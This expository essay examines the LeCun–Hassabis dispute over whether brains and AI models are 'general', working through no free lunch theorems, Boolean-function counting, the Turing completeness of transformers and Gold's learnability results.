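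Looking times are an indirect measure, and psychologists argue about how much knowledge they reveal. Some animal evidence is more direct. Rats raised in darkness avoided an apparent drop the first time they saw one.

These results support LeCun's premise that evolution equipped people for particular parts of the world. But Spelke uses them to explain why children learn quickly and flexibly in many environments. As far as anyone has tested, people share these systems with other animals, including some birds and fish, so the systems can't explain why only people learn algebra. Spelke suggests that infants move beyond core knowledge because of something uniquely human that emerges as they begin to learn language.

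Faces are another standard example of specialization. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues reported that 12 of the 15 people they scanned had a region that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. Xiao and colleagues report that this region, the fusiform face area, can also respond when people born blind touch a face, which suggests that it doesn't need visual experience to become selective for faces. But Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues note that researchers often struggle to find a distinct response to faces there in young children, and that it grows until late adolescence. A dedicated region is weak evidence of an inborn ability in any case, because the region for written words is also dedicated, and people have to learn to read.

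### Learning arbitrary rules

To argue that there is much people can't learn, LeCun would need evidence other than faces and infants' intuitions about objects. He could use an experiment that Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published in 1961. They asked people to learn how to sort eight items into two groups of four. The items differed in three ways, such as shape, color and size, with two possibilities for each. People guessed, heard whether they were right, and kept going until they had learned the rule.

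Eight items that differ in three features can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. If it doesn't matter which feature is which, these fall into six types. The easiest type depends on one feature, such as color, with black items in one group and white items in the other. The next easiest depends on two, such as black triangles and white squares in one group, and white triangles and black squares in the other. Three types of intermediate difficulty involve all three features but let people use a rough rule with exceptions. In the hardest type, changing any one feature of an item moves it to the other group. Similar-looking items therefore tend to belong in different groups, and most people end up memorizing all eight.

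The hardest rule has a short description. Items with an odd number of the features "black", "triangular" and "large" go in one group, and items with an even number go in the other. For a program that counts features, this would be as easy as sorting by color. People find it hard because they look for other kinds of rules first.

Eight items are few enough to memorize. With 20 two-way features there would be 1,048,576 items, and someone learning an arbitrary division of them would have to memorize the answer for each one. Nobody could do that, but a computer could store all the answers in about 130 kilobytes. This is better evidence for LeCun than chess, because people can't do the task even passably. His calculation about the optic nerve concerns rules of this kind on a far larger scale. But a truly arbitrary division has no pattern to find, so the computer can't work out an answer it hasn't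 stored either, and its advantage here is memory.

### The g factor

Psychologists have measured something called general intelligence for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. The same is true of mental tests. People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic and at completing visual patterns, although the correlations are far from perfect. A statistical technique called factor analysis can summarize these correlations as one factor, which Spearman called g. This factor typically accounts for around 40 to 50 percent of the differences in people's scores on a varied set of tests.

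The g factor is real in the sense that the correlations are real, but it describes differences between people. A correlation between two tests shows whether people who score above average on one also tend to score above average on the other. It doesn't show how good the average is, or whether people can do other kinds of tasks. If everyone's score on every test doubled, the correlations would stay the same, and so would g.

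The choice of tests adds to the problem. Psychologists leave out any test on which everyone scores zero, because it can't correlate with anything. Their tests cover only what at least some people can do, as do several test batteries for AGI. A species with a very narrow set of abilities could therefore have a strong g factor if its members differed consistently within that set.

g also doesn't prove that each person has a single general ability, as Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose the mind contained 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test drew on a random 50 of them. Any two tests would share about 25, half of what each one uses, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor even though no general ability existed.

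### If the optic nerve were scrambled

About a million fibers run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them at birth and rejoined them in a random order that stayed the same for life, could the child learn to see? The brain would receive exactly as much information as before, but signals from neighboring points in the eye would arrive in unrelated places.

A sufficiently general learner could gradually work out the original layout of the fibers by tracking which ones behave alike. Neighboring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so their fibers tend to be active together. A million fibers make about 500 billion pairs, which a computer could compare.

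The brain would have much more trouble, because cells in the early visual cortex get most of their input from a small area. They can detect an edge because the signals from neighboring points arrive close together, and the scrambling would spread those signals across the whole visual cortex. LeCun's best-known invention, the convolutional neural network, also relies on neighboring points being related, and it does worse when the points of every image are shuffled in the same way. A simpler network that connects every point to every cell in its first layer does equally well with or without the shuffling.

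The evidence for flexibility doesn't cover this case. In the rewired ferrets, the fibers from the eye still formed an orderly map of the visual scene in the auditory cortex. The vibrators in Bach-y-Rita's chair kept neighboring points of the picture next to each other on the skin. In the 1890s George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down and learned to get around within days, but the lenses also kept neighboring points together. The brain may also be set up for an orderly map before it has seen anything. Xiao and colleagues report that connections between visual areas keep much of their usual layout even in people born without eyes. Spelke describes waves of activity in the eyes of unborn mice that resemble what an animal sees as it moves forward.

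The child would probably learn to tell day from night and to notice a light being switched on, since neither requires knowing where each fiber comes from. Recognizing a face would probably be impossible, or at least far harder than for other children. Nobody can be sure, because the experiment would be unethical and no one has done it.

Researchers could run a harmless version, though, by shuffling the connections between the camera and the 400 vibrators in a chair like Bach-y-Rita's and letting volunteers practice. There would be only 79,800 pairs of vibrators to compare. If the volunteers learned to recognize a telephone, human perception would be more general than its wiring suggests. If they still couldn't after hundreds of hours, LeCun would have an example of a problem that people can describe and could easily write a program to solve, but can't learn to solve by perception alone.

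## Counting all possible problems: the optic-nerve calculation and the no free lunch theorem

LeCun's argument about a scrambled optic nerve rests on a guess about what a child could learn. His second argument about the nerve needs only arithmetic. He counts every possible yes-or-no question about the nerve's signals and every possible brain, and finds far more questions than brains. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, he called this a "quasi mathematical demonstration" and said only that the visual cortex could handle a tiny fraction of the questions. In his December 2025 reply to Hassabis, he added an estimate of the brain's capacity, which allows the argument to be checked.

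### The optic-nerve calculation

The calculation is easiest to follow with three nerve fibers instead of a million. Suppose each fiber is either on (1) or off (0), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs, from 000 to 111. A Boolean function is a rule that gives a yes or a no for every possible input, such as "yes if the first fiber is on". Each of the eight inputs can independently get either answer, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions. A few of them are easy to describe, but the answers given by most look as random as eight coin tosses.

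In general, n fibers have 2^n possible inputs and 2^(2^n) Boolean functions. Four fibers have 65,536 functions, five have over 4 billion, and six have about 18 quintillion.

LeCun treats each of the optic nerve's million fibers as simply on or off, although real fibers can carry more information by firing at different rates. Even on this assumption, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, a number with 301,030 digits. The number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000). Nobody could write this number out, because its digit count is itself 301,030 digits long.

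LeCun then estimates how many different brains there could be. He assumes a brain has 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. Describing the whole brain then takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, or 400 terabytes, so there can be at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) distinct brains. A brain in a particular state gives only one answer to each input, so it computes only one function. Two brains might compute the same function, so the number of functions brains can compute is at most the number of possible brains.

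So the brain can represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of the 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. The first exponent has 16 digits and the second has 301,030. LeCun concluded that people are "ridiculously" specialized.

The limit applies to anything people could learn as well as what they already know. Learning changes the synapses in a brain, but the count already includes the brain that results.

The details of LeCun's estimate hardly matter. A full description of a brain would also have to include the wiring, which he left out. With 10^11 neurons, recording which ones each synapse connects takes about 37 more bits per synapse and roughly doubles the total. A person can also answer many different questions about the same picture, but even a question a thousand pages long would add only a few tens of millions of bits to 3.2 × 10^15.

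### How large an arbitrary function fits in a brain

For the brain to be able to store any function of the optic nerve's signals, the nerve could have at most 51 fibers, or 52 if the brain's wiring also counts as storage. An arbitrary function takes one bit of storage for each possible input, because a function with no pattern can't be compressed. A function of 51 bits has 2^51 inputs and so needs about 2.25 × 10^15 bits, which fits within LeCun's figure of 3.2 × 10^15 for the brain. A function of 52 bits needs about 4.5 × 10^15, which doesn't fit.

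A brain that did nothing else could just about store an arbitrary way of sorting black-and-white pictures of seven dots by seven (49 dots) into two groups, but it couldn't do the same for pictures of eight dots by eight (64 dots).

Time is a tighter limit than memory. A person who memorized one answer every second without sleeping would need 71 million years to cover all 2^51 inputs. The same person could finish a function of 31 bits in 68 years.

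Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had used a similar count in 1949 to study machines. He compared the number of possible circuits with a given number of switches to the number of Boolean functions. There are far fewer small circuits than functions, and Shannon proved that, as n grows, almost all functions of n inputs need a circuit with about 2^n/n switches or more. For 100 inputs, that is over 10^28 switches, more than the number of atoms in a human body. For a million inputs, it is about 10^301,024.

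Shannon's result means that no arrangement of a feasible number of parts can compute a typical function of a million bits, so organizing the brain better wouldn't help. But the same limit applies to electronic circuits, so it gives no reason to think that people are more specialized than computers.

Almost all functions need circuits this large, but many interesting ones need far smaller circuits. For example, a chain of 999,999 simple logic gates can compute whether an odd number of a million fibers are on. Each gate combines one new fiber with the result so far. The function has as many inputs as any other in LeCun's count, but it has a pattern that allows a small circuit to compute it.

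### The no free lunch theorem

Unlike LeCun's calculation, which concerns the functions a brain can hold, the no free lunch theorem concerns the functions a learner can work out from examples, however much memory it has. David Wolpert published the version for learning in 1996, showing that if every possible function counts equally, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on inputs they haven't seen. For yes-or-no questions, that average is 50 percent.

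The case of three fibers shows why. Suppose a learning program sees the correct answers for five of the eight inputs and has to predict the other three. Of the 256 functions, 32 × 8, only 8 agree with the five answers it has seen, because each of the three missing answers could still be yes or no. Whatever the program predicts, it will do as follows across those eight functions:

| Correct predictions out of 3 | Number of functions | Total correct |
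|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All cases | 8 | 12 out of 24 |

The program gets half of its predictions right on average. A clever program can't improve on this, because for each unseen input the right answer is yes in four of the eight functions and no in the other four. Tossing a coin works just as well, and so does finding the most plausible pattern and predicting the opposite.

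Now suppose the function always outputs either a particular one of the three input bits or its opposite, and the program is built to consider only such functions. There are six of them. Any two agree on at most four of the eight inputs, so only one can match all five answers the program has seen. The program can then predict the other three answers with 100 percent accuracy, up from 50 percent, because the possibilities were narrowed before it saw any examples.

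If the program applies the same assumption where it is false, its extra errors offset this success. Suppose the five answers fit "copy the second bit" and the program predicts the other three by that rule. It will get all three right for one of the eight functions that fit the answers. For the other seven, it will get only 9 of 21 predictions right, or 43 percent. Across all eight functions, it still gets 12 of 24 right, or half.

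A large input doesn't by itself make learning hard. With a million fibers, there are two million functions that copy or negate one fiber, and a learner who can choose the examples needs only 21 examples to identify the right function. In the first example, every fiber is off, and the answer shows whether the function copies or negates. The learner then numbers the fibers in binary, using 20 digits. In the second example, the learner turns on every fiber whose first digit is 1, in the third every fiber whose second digit is 1, and so on. These 20 answers, flipped if the function negates, are the digits of the right fiber's number.

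In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about search, where the aim is to find the best option among many. If all possible ways of assigning values to the options count equally, every search method that never checks the same option twice does equally well on average, including one that picks options at random.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) also describes a version of the theorem that doesn't use averages. In this version, every learner has some task that it will probably do badly but another learner would do perfectly. This is closer to what people usually mean when they say nobody can be good at everything. But it guarantees only that such a task exists, and the task could be one that never comes up.

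Goldfeder and colleagues use the 1997 theorem against definitions of AGI that claim true generality. They argue that a system with finite energy will do better by concentrating on a finite set of tasks than by spreading its energy over infinitely many, because each task's share would approach zero. This argument is separate from Wolpert's theorems, which would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy. A general learner also doesn't have to divide its effort among all possible tasks in advance. A person who could learn any human language needs to study only the ones that turn out to be useful.

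### Problems without a pattern

LeCun's calculation and the no free lunch theorem share the weakness of counting a function with no pattern as much as one with a pattern. Functions without a pattern are so much more common that they determine the result, but people rarely have a reason to learn one.

No physical object could do well by this standard either. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom stored one bit, the universe could hold an arbitrary function of at most 265 input bits. That is enough to sort black-and-white pictures of 16 by 16 dots in any arbitrary way, but not pictures of 17 by 17. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each could hold an arbitrary function of 43 input bits, slightly fewer than LeCun's estimate for a brain. If being specialized means falling short of this standard, then everything is specialized, and calling people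 specialized doesn't distinguish them from anything else.

The count also misses differences that ought to matter. By LeCun's own reasoning, a child who could learn to see normally through any scrambled optic nerve would have a much more general visual system than other people. Specifying any one scrambling of a million fibers takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. Allowing for every possible scrambling would therefore raise the brain's exponent only from 3.2 × 10^15 to about 3.20000002 × 10^15, and the child would still count as "ridiculously" specialized.

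So the scrambled-nerve experiment is the better of the two arguments, because it tests whether people can learn something with a pattern that another learner could work out.

AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, makes the same objection to using the no free lunch theorems against AGI. Some people have argued that the theorems make fully general intelligence impossible and that worries about AGI are therefore overblown. The site replies that the theorems hold only over all theoretically possible sequences, while an AGI would only have to work in our universe, which is highly structured.

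### Simple patterns in data and in neural networks

Goldblum and three colleagues put this objection in mathematical form and tested it on real data. All four worked at LeCun's university, and two of them wrote a guide to self-supervised learning with him in the same year, so they are not hostile to him.

They measured how much pattern something has by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than they are, because there aren't enough short programs for all of them. At most one string in 512 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself, and at most one in about 524,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter.

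A model that predicts data well can also be used to compress it. Suppose a million yes-or-no labels have no obvious order, but a model predicts them with 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time. Someone who has the model needs only about 469,000 more bits to recover every label, because the model predicts most of them correctly. If the model itself takes 100,000 bits, the total is 569,000, well below a million. Good predictions are therefore evidence of a pattern, as long as the model's size is counted too. Goldblum and colleagues used this connection between prediction and compression to prove a no free lunch theorem of their own. If the labels are random and there are enough of them, then almost certainly no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the examples it has already seen.

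Real labels turned out to be far from random. The researchers compressed the labels of most of the tables they tried, and of two standard collections of photographs, far below the size that random labels would need. For the photographs, they could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that a randomly chosen function had produced the labels. This is hardly surprising, since a photograph is labeled "frog" because it shows a frog. The more useful finding is that the same learner can pick up patterns in quite different kinds of data.

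In one experiment, they turned tables of data on topics such as airline delays and web page clicks into small images, with one pixel for each column. They then trained convolutional networks on these images, even though neighboring pixels were unrelated. The networks still predicted well on examples they hadn't seen, and their preference for simple functions could account for nearly all of that success. So a learner built for one kind of problem can be useful on very different kinds, although it may do worse on them than a learner built for the purpose.

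They also tested language models for a bias toward simple patterns. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from multiplying each position i, counting from 0, by i + 2. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. GPT-2, an older model, already tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences when its parameters were random, before any training, which suggests that the bias does not come entirely from human writing.

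Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program can choose the method for each problem, although people often take no free lunch to mean that an expert must do so. They calculated that if a program picked the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 examples, the winner's error rate on new examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. Together, the program and the models it chooses from form a single learner, which can handle a very wide range of problems. Goldblum and colleagues say the theorems are not directly relevant to building real systems.

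That answer is right about the theorems, but a learner can still have large gaps in its abilities. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, use a limited amount of computation on each input, so they can't carry out many simple procedures that would generalize well. Also, the evidence comes from neural networks, and people may favor different patterns. In the sorting experiments by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, the rule about odd numbers of features was the hardest for people to learn, even though its description is short.

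### What Hassabis concedes

Hassabis accepted the theorem from the start, and with it some specialization around what The Decoder called the "target distribution". This is the range of problems a system has to learn, with common ones counting for more. How much he conceded depends on how wide that range is. A chess program's target distribution is chess positions. If a person's target distribution is everything that happens in the natural world, specializing in it excludes very little that anyone cares about.

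Hassabis thinks that learning can reach about that far. In a published conversation with James Manyika, he said that most things in nature have stable structure, so a neural network could potentially learn them. This is a guess, and it could be wrong for some things in nature, such as the exact motion of the molecules in a gas or the weather two months from now.

His other claim, that a brain with unlimited time and memory could learn anything computable, is consistent with the no free lunch theorem. The theorem applies only to inputs the learner hasn't seen, and a learner with unlimited data would eventually see the answer for every input. The theorem also weights all problems equally, while Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence gives more weight to simple ones.

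### LeCun's reply

In his reply to Hassabis, LeCun acknowledged that most of the functions he counts look completely random to people. He thinks this supports him, because people ignore such functions and so don't notice how many there are. He quoted Einstein's remark that the most incomprehensible thing about the world is that it is comprehensible. LeCun takes this to mean that the world could have been organized in countless ways, and that people are lucky to understand a tiny part of the way it is and treat the rest as entropy. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had compared this to Kolmogorov complexity, saying that every string of bits is random except for the ones that you can actually write down.

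LeCun answers the objection by saying that a mind that can handle only problems with a pattern is specialized in those problems, so "general" is the wrong word for it. The description is accurate, and Hassabis has agreed to most of it, but it is a strange reason to give up the word. "General" nearly always means general across some understood range. A general hospital can't treat diseases that no human body could have, but nobody calls it a specialist clinic for that reason. LeCun is free to use a stricter meaning of "general", but then he can't also use "specialized" in its ordinary sense to suggest that people are narrow.

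Einstein's remark can also support the other side. If the world is comprehensible, then an ability to find patterns is useful almost everywhere in it, and evolution could have produced a broad ability while selecting for a few particular uses.

LeCun's best response would be that people notice only the patterns that suit them, so the world may have much more structure than they think. Mathematics gives this some support. Nobody can prove that a long string of data can't be generated by a short program, so data that looks random may have a hidden pattern. Encryption depends on this. A short program and a short key can turn a page of English into something that looks like noise, and anyone with the key can recover every word. But cryptographers design these systems so that computers without the key can't find the pattern either, so encrypted text doesn't show that people are more specialized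 than machines.

LeCun's argument would be stronger if it used patterns that people miss and other learners find. Suppose there are 20 switches, and a lamp lights up when an odd number of the switches in a certain group are on. Any switch might belong to the group, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible rules. Someone who watches the switches change at random will probably never work out the rule. A computer program can do it with simple algebra, usually after a little more than 20 examples.

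This example supports LeCun less than it seems to, because a person who is told what kind of rule to expect can find it in 20 tries, by turning on one switch at a time and writing down whether the lamp lights. The person's brain is no better at spotting such rules by eye than before, but one sentence of explanation was enough to replace the assumptions that made the problem hopeless. A learner that can change its assumptions so easily is much less specialized than its first guesses suggest.

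## Hassabis's claim that brains can learn anything computable

Hassabis accepts that no learner can do well on every possible problem. His case for calling people general rests on what a learner could master with as much time, memory and data as it needed. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some architectures can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.
2. Brains and AI foundation models are approximately architectures of this kind.
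3. Brains and foundation models are therefore general.

"When we say general, we mean general learning," Hassabis told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, an interview at Davos a month after the exchange with LeCun. He also thinks that "computable" leaves out very little. He said in Google DeepMind's *The future of intelligence*, a podcast with the mathematician Hannah Fry, that nobody has so far found anything non-computable in the universe. If everything in nature is computable, a system that could learn anything computable could learn how anything in nature behaves.

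### How a Turing machine works

A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head. The table then gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the machine's new state, which determines the rules it will use next.

A Turing machine with one state and three rules can add one to a binary number of any length if its head starts on the last digit.

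| Symbol read | Symbol to write | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Move one square left and use the table again |
| 0 | 1 | Stop |
| Blank | 1 | Stop |

Given 1011, which is binary for 11, the machine changes the last 1 to a 0 and moves left, does the same to the next 1, then changes the 0 to a 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is 12. Given 111, the machine changes all three 1s to 0s and writes a 1 on the blank square to their left, making 1000.

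This machine can only add one, but Turing discovered that a single machine can do the work of all the others. A universal Turing machine starts with a coded description of another machine on its tape, along with that machine's input, and carries out the other machine's rules step by step. Today we would call that description a program.

A universal Turing machine can be tiny. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) uses one with 15 states and two symbols, so its rule table has only 30 entries. Anything that can simulate this machine is Turing complete. Ordinary computers could do so fully if their memory were unlimited.

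### Brains with pens and paper

LeCun conceded on X that a properly trained human brain with an unlimited supply of pens and paper is Turing complete. Someone who can look up entries in a 30-entry table, write a 0 or a 1, and move one square along can run any program. Turing modeled his machine on a clerk doing sums on squared paper, so a clerk should be able to do what the machine does.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, are more grudging, and write that the approximate Turing completeness of brains is "far from an obvious fact". This is reasonable if they mean a brain without paper to write on. LeCun estimates that a brain's synapses hold 3.2 × 10^15 bits, and no device with a finite memory can do everything that a Turing machine can. For example, it can't always determine whether two strings of digits are the same when it receives one after the other. If the strings are long enough,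 some two different ones will leave it in the same state, so it will treat them alike.

A laptop's memory is also limited, but it can hold far more digits than most people, who start to lose them after about seven. All physical computers are only approximately Turing machines, as Hassabis said of brains. A person working from memory is a poor approximation, but one with a notebook is a much better one.

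### What a transformer can compute

Most foundation models are transformers, networks that produce one token at a time based on the text so far. A transformer that has to answer immediately is far from Turing complete. It has a fixed number of layers, so it can't carry out a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results limit such transformers to a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve.

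Transformers can do more if they write down some working before they answer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much more:

| Working, for an input of n tokens | Tokens of working if n is 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Can't always tell whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets |
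| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Little or nothing more, and still can't solve the route problem |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape can do |
| Proportional to a power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps proportional to a power of n, including the route problem |

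The entries about what transformers can't do depend on standard conjectures that nobody has proved.

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) showed in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if it can write out unlimited intermediate steps. Each output of their transformer records one step of the machine, from which the network can work out what the machine wrote and which way its head moved. The transformer keeps no copy of the tape, so it has to work out which symbol is under the head. It adds up all the moves so far to find the head's position, then looks back to the last time the head was there and copies what the machine wrote. If the head has never been there, it uses the symbol from the original input.

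Pérez and colleagues assumed that the network could store numbers with unlimited precision, and pointed out that it is not Turing complete otherwise. Real models round numbers to 16 or even 8 bits. Later proofs have relaxed some assumptions and introduced others. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) keep the precision and the number of parameters fixed, but their model needs a longer context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) for computations that use more memory.

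In *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) object that proofs like these describe a family of models, with bigger models for longer problems. Companies deploy one model and use it for everything. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer with fixed precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, however many intermediate steps it writes.

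Part of the problem is that a transformer takes weighted averages over the text so far, so each token tends to count for less as the text gets longer. Qiao and colleagues proved that even with unlimited precision, changing one token in an input of n tokens changes the output of a network with L layers by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. That limit shrinks toward zero as n grows, but changing one digit in a long sum changes the answer. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), Jiang, Hahn and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying the attention scores, which determine the weights, by log n, so that a few tokens can keep most of the weight even in a long text.

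These limits probably matter little in practice. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) studies transformers that round their numbers as real ones do. To imitate a longer computation, the network needs more and wider layers, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles that logarithm. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of around 10^38 tokens, far more text than anyone will ever produce. A large transformer can therefore be approximately Turing complete in much the same sense as a laptop.

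### Giving the model a notebook

External memory helps a language model for the same reason that paper helps a person. Schuurmans noted that a model reading a limited amount of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. He connected a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory and wrote prompts to make it simulate the 15-state universal machine. The model gave the right output for every prompt that could come up, so the model and the memory together could run any program.

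*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) uses a growing string of text as the tape, with no separate memory. The model reads from the front of the string and adds its output to the end. With a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a system that can simulate the same universal machine.

Cui and colleagues argue that how a system handles text that no longer fits in the context window matters more than the model itself. Some coding tools replace old text with a short summary. If the model and the summary's maximum length are fixed, the whole system is again a finite automaton, and it can't always tell whether two long strings match. A system that keeps all the text in a queue, and adds one token for each token it removes, can do whatever a computer can do with memory proportional to the input. A system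 that can read and write an unlimited memory is Turing complete. Hassabis's description therefore fits an AI agent that can write to files better than it fits a model alone.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) poses the most serious problem for Hassabis. The researchers first got Llama 4, a trained model, to apply all 1,857 rules of a slightly smaller universal system. They then tried untrained networks with random parameters. They trained only a codebook, which translated the system's symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, the random networks also applied every rule correctly.

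If a random network that has learned nothing is just as Turing complete as Llama 4, then Turing completeness can't be what makes Llama 4 more general. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't expand what it can compute.

### Running a program and learning one

According to The Decoder, Hassabis said in his post that a general system could *learn* anything computable "in the Turing Machine sense", but Turing completeness guarantees only that a system could *run* anything computable. A new laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and nobody thinks that this makes it intelligent, because someone has to write the program first. To learn, a system has to find a suitable program itself, from examples or experience.

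Pérez and colleagues say that being Turing complete doesn't ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by a standard search method. Models that periodically summarized their working reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all their working failed once it got too long, though larger models did better. Brösamle and Eckstein also mention that transformers are hard to train even on some tasks that finite automata can do.

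Hassabis could reply that people often learn by being told, and that with clear enough instructions and enough paper, a person can learn to carry out any computable procedure. This is true, and no other animal seems to have this ability. But someone else must already have worked out the procedure, and a laptop gains much the same ability when someone installs software on it.

Hassabis has a better reply, which is that a Turing complete system can run learning programs as well as other programs. This reply fails because no program can learn everything computable from examples. If one could, any Turing complete system could run it, and his premise about architectures would be true.

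### Why no program can learn everything computable

E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967. In his version of learning, someone chooses a computable rule that gives a yes or a no for every whole number. The learner sees the answers for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and after each answer it guesses a program for the rule. It succeeds if it eventually guesses a correct program and never changes its guess again. It has unlimited time and memory, and it doesn't have to know when it has succeeded.

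An opponent with a copy of the learning program can construct a rule that the program never learns. Suppose the learner has seen a few answers and is guessing program P. The remaining answers could be all yes or all no, and P can't be right in both cases. A learner that could learn every rule would have to give up P in at least one of them. The opponent runs the copy on both continuations until it changes its guess on one, then adds the answers up to that change to the rule. The opponent repeats this with each new guess, without end. The resulting rule is computable, because the opponent builds it by a fixed procedure, but the learner changes its guess infinitely many times.

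The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a simpler argument of this kind in 1963. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, you can build a string by running the program and always writing down the digit it didn't predict. The string is computable, and the program gets every digit wrong. For example, suppose a program first predicts 0 and then always predicts that the last digit will repeat. The resulting string is 101010..., which most children could continue.

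Defeating a better predictor takes a more complicated string. A program can generate such a string by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction, so it needs to be only slightly longer than the predictor. Shane Legg showed in 2006 that, as a result, a predictor that can learn every string generated by a program of up to a million bits must be roughly a million bits long or longer. Such a predictor exists for any limit on program length, but no single predictor works for all limits. Legg also showed that, beyond a certain complexity, mathematicians can't prove that any particular predictor is that powerful.

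Hassabis's premise that some architecture can learn anything computable is therefore false if it means that one learner could learn every computable function from examples. If it means only that each function has some learner, the premise is true but almost trivial, because a program that always guesses "even numbers only" is a perfect learner of that rule. Hassabis also can't defend the premise by saying that brains do something no program can, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes, because Hassabis calls the brain an approximate Turing machine.

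These limits give LeCun's position little support, though. The argument proves that a learner must fail on some rules, but those rules may all be about as complicated as the learner. If a brain takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits to describe, the rule it is certain to fail on might need a program of about that size. People also fail to learn far simpler rules, but we need experiments to find out which ones.

### What a patient learner can learn

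A weaker version of Hassabis's claim holds. Suppose the learner knows a limit on how long the right program takes to answer, such as n² steps for a number with n digits. The learner can then list all programs from shortest to longest and guess the first one that gives the right answer to every example so far within the limit. When that program fails on a new example, the learner moves to the next one that fits. If the right program is the thousandth on the list, the learner will change its guess at most 999 times.

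Without the time limit, the learner could wait forever for a program that never produces an output, since Turing's proof means it can't always identify such programs in advance. The limit also explains why Gold's theorem doesn't apply. An opponent can still construct a rule that defeats this learner, but computing the rule takes longer than the limit allows.

Learning by testing every possible program would take far too long, and no brain or foundation model learns this way. A 100-bit program contains only about as much information as 12 characters of text, but there are about 1.3 × 10^30 such programs. A computer that tested a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

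Learning a rule is much easier when the examples show every step of the computation as well as the answer. Jiang and colleagues proved that an idealized learner shown these steps can learn any computable yes-or-no rule from examples of limited length, and then apply it correctly to longer inputs. This doesn't contradict Gold's theorem, because their learner sees more than the answers. It only has to learn how to get from one step to the next, which is quick to compute.

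Li and Wang come closer to supporting Hassabis's claim. They point out that a fixed transformer with a long enough context window could run a search method that Leonid Levin described in 1973. It tries all programs at once, giving shorter ones more time. On any problem whose solutions are easy to check, it is as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant factor. But that constant roughly doubles with every bit in the best program, so for a program of 100 bits it is again about 10^30. The method also needs a way to check solutions, and a few examples of an unknown rule don't provide one.

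Hassabis seems to know that efficiency matters. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he said in July 2025 that he was spending his spare time on whether neural networks can efficiently solve a distinct class of problems that corresponds to natural systems with structure. If he could show that brains efficiently learn most of that class, he would have a much better argument than the one about Turing machines, and experiments could test his claim.

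### LeCun's objection about efficiency

LeCun's main reply to Hassabis is that the brain is too inefficient for its Turing completeness to matter. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems", though the same is true of any computer.

People are certainly inefficient at step-by-step computation. A laptop can do a billion simple operations in a second. A person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would take about 32 years to do as many. The person would also make mistakes. Someone who got one step in 10,000 wrong would have about one chance in 22,000 of completing 100,000 steps without an error, although checking each page of work would help.

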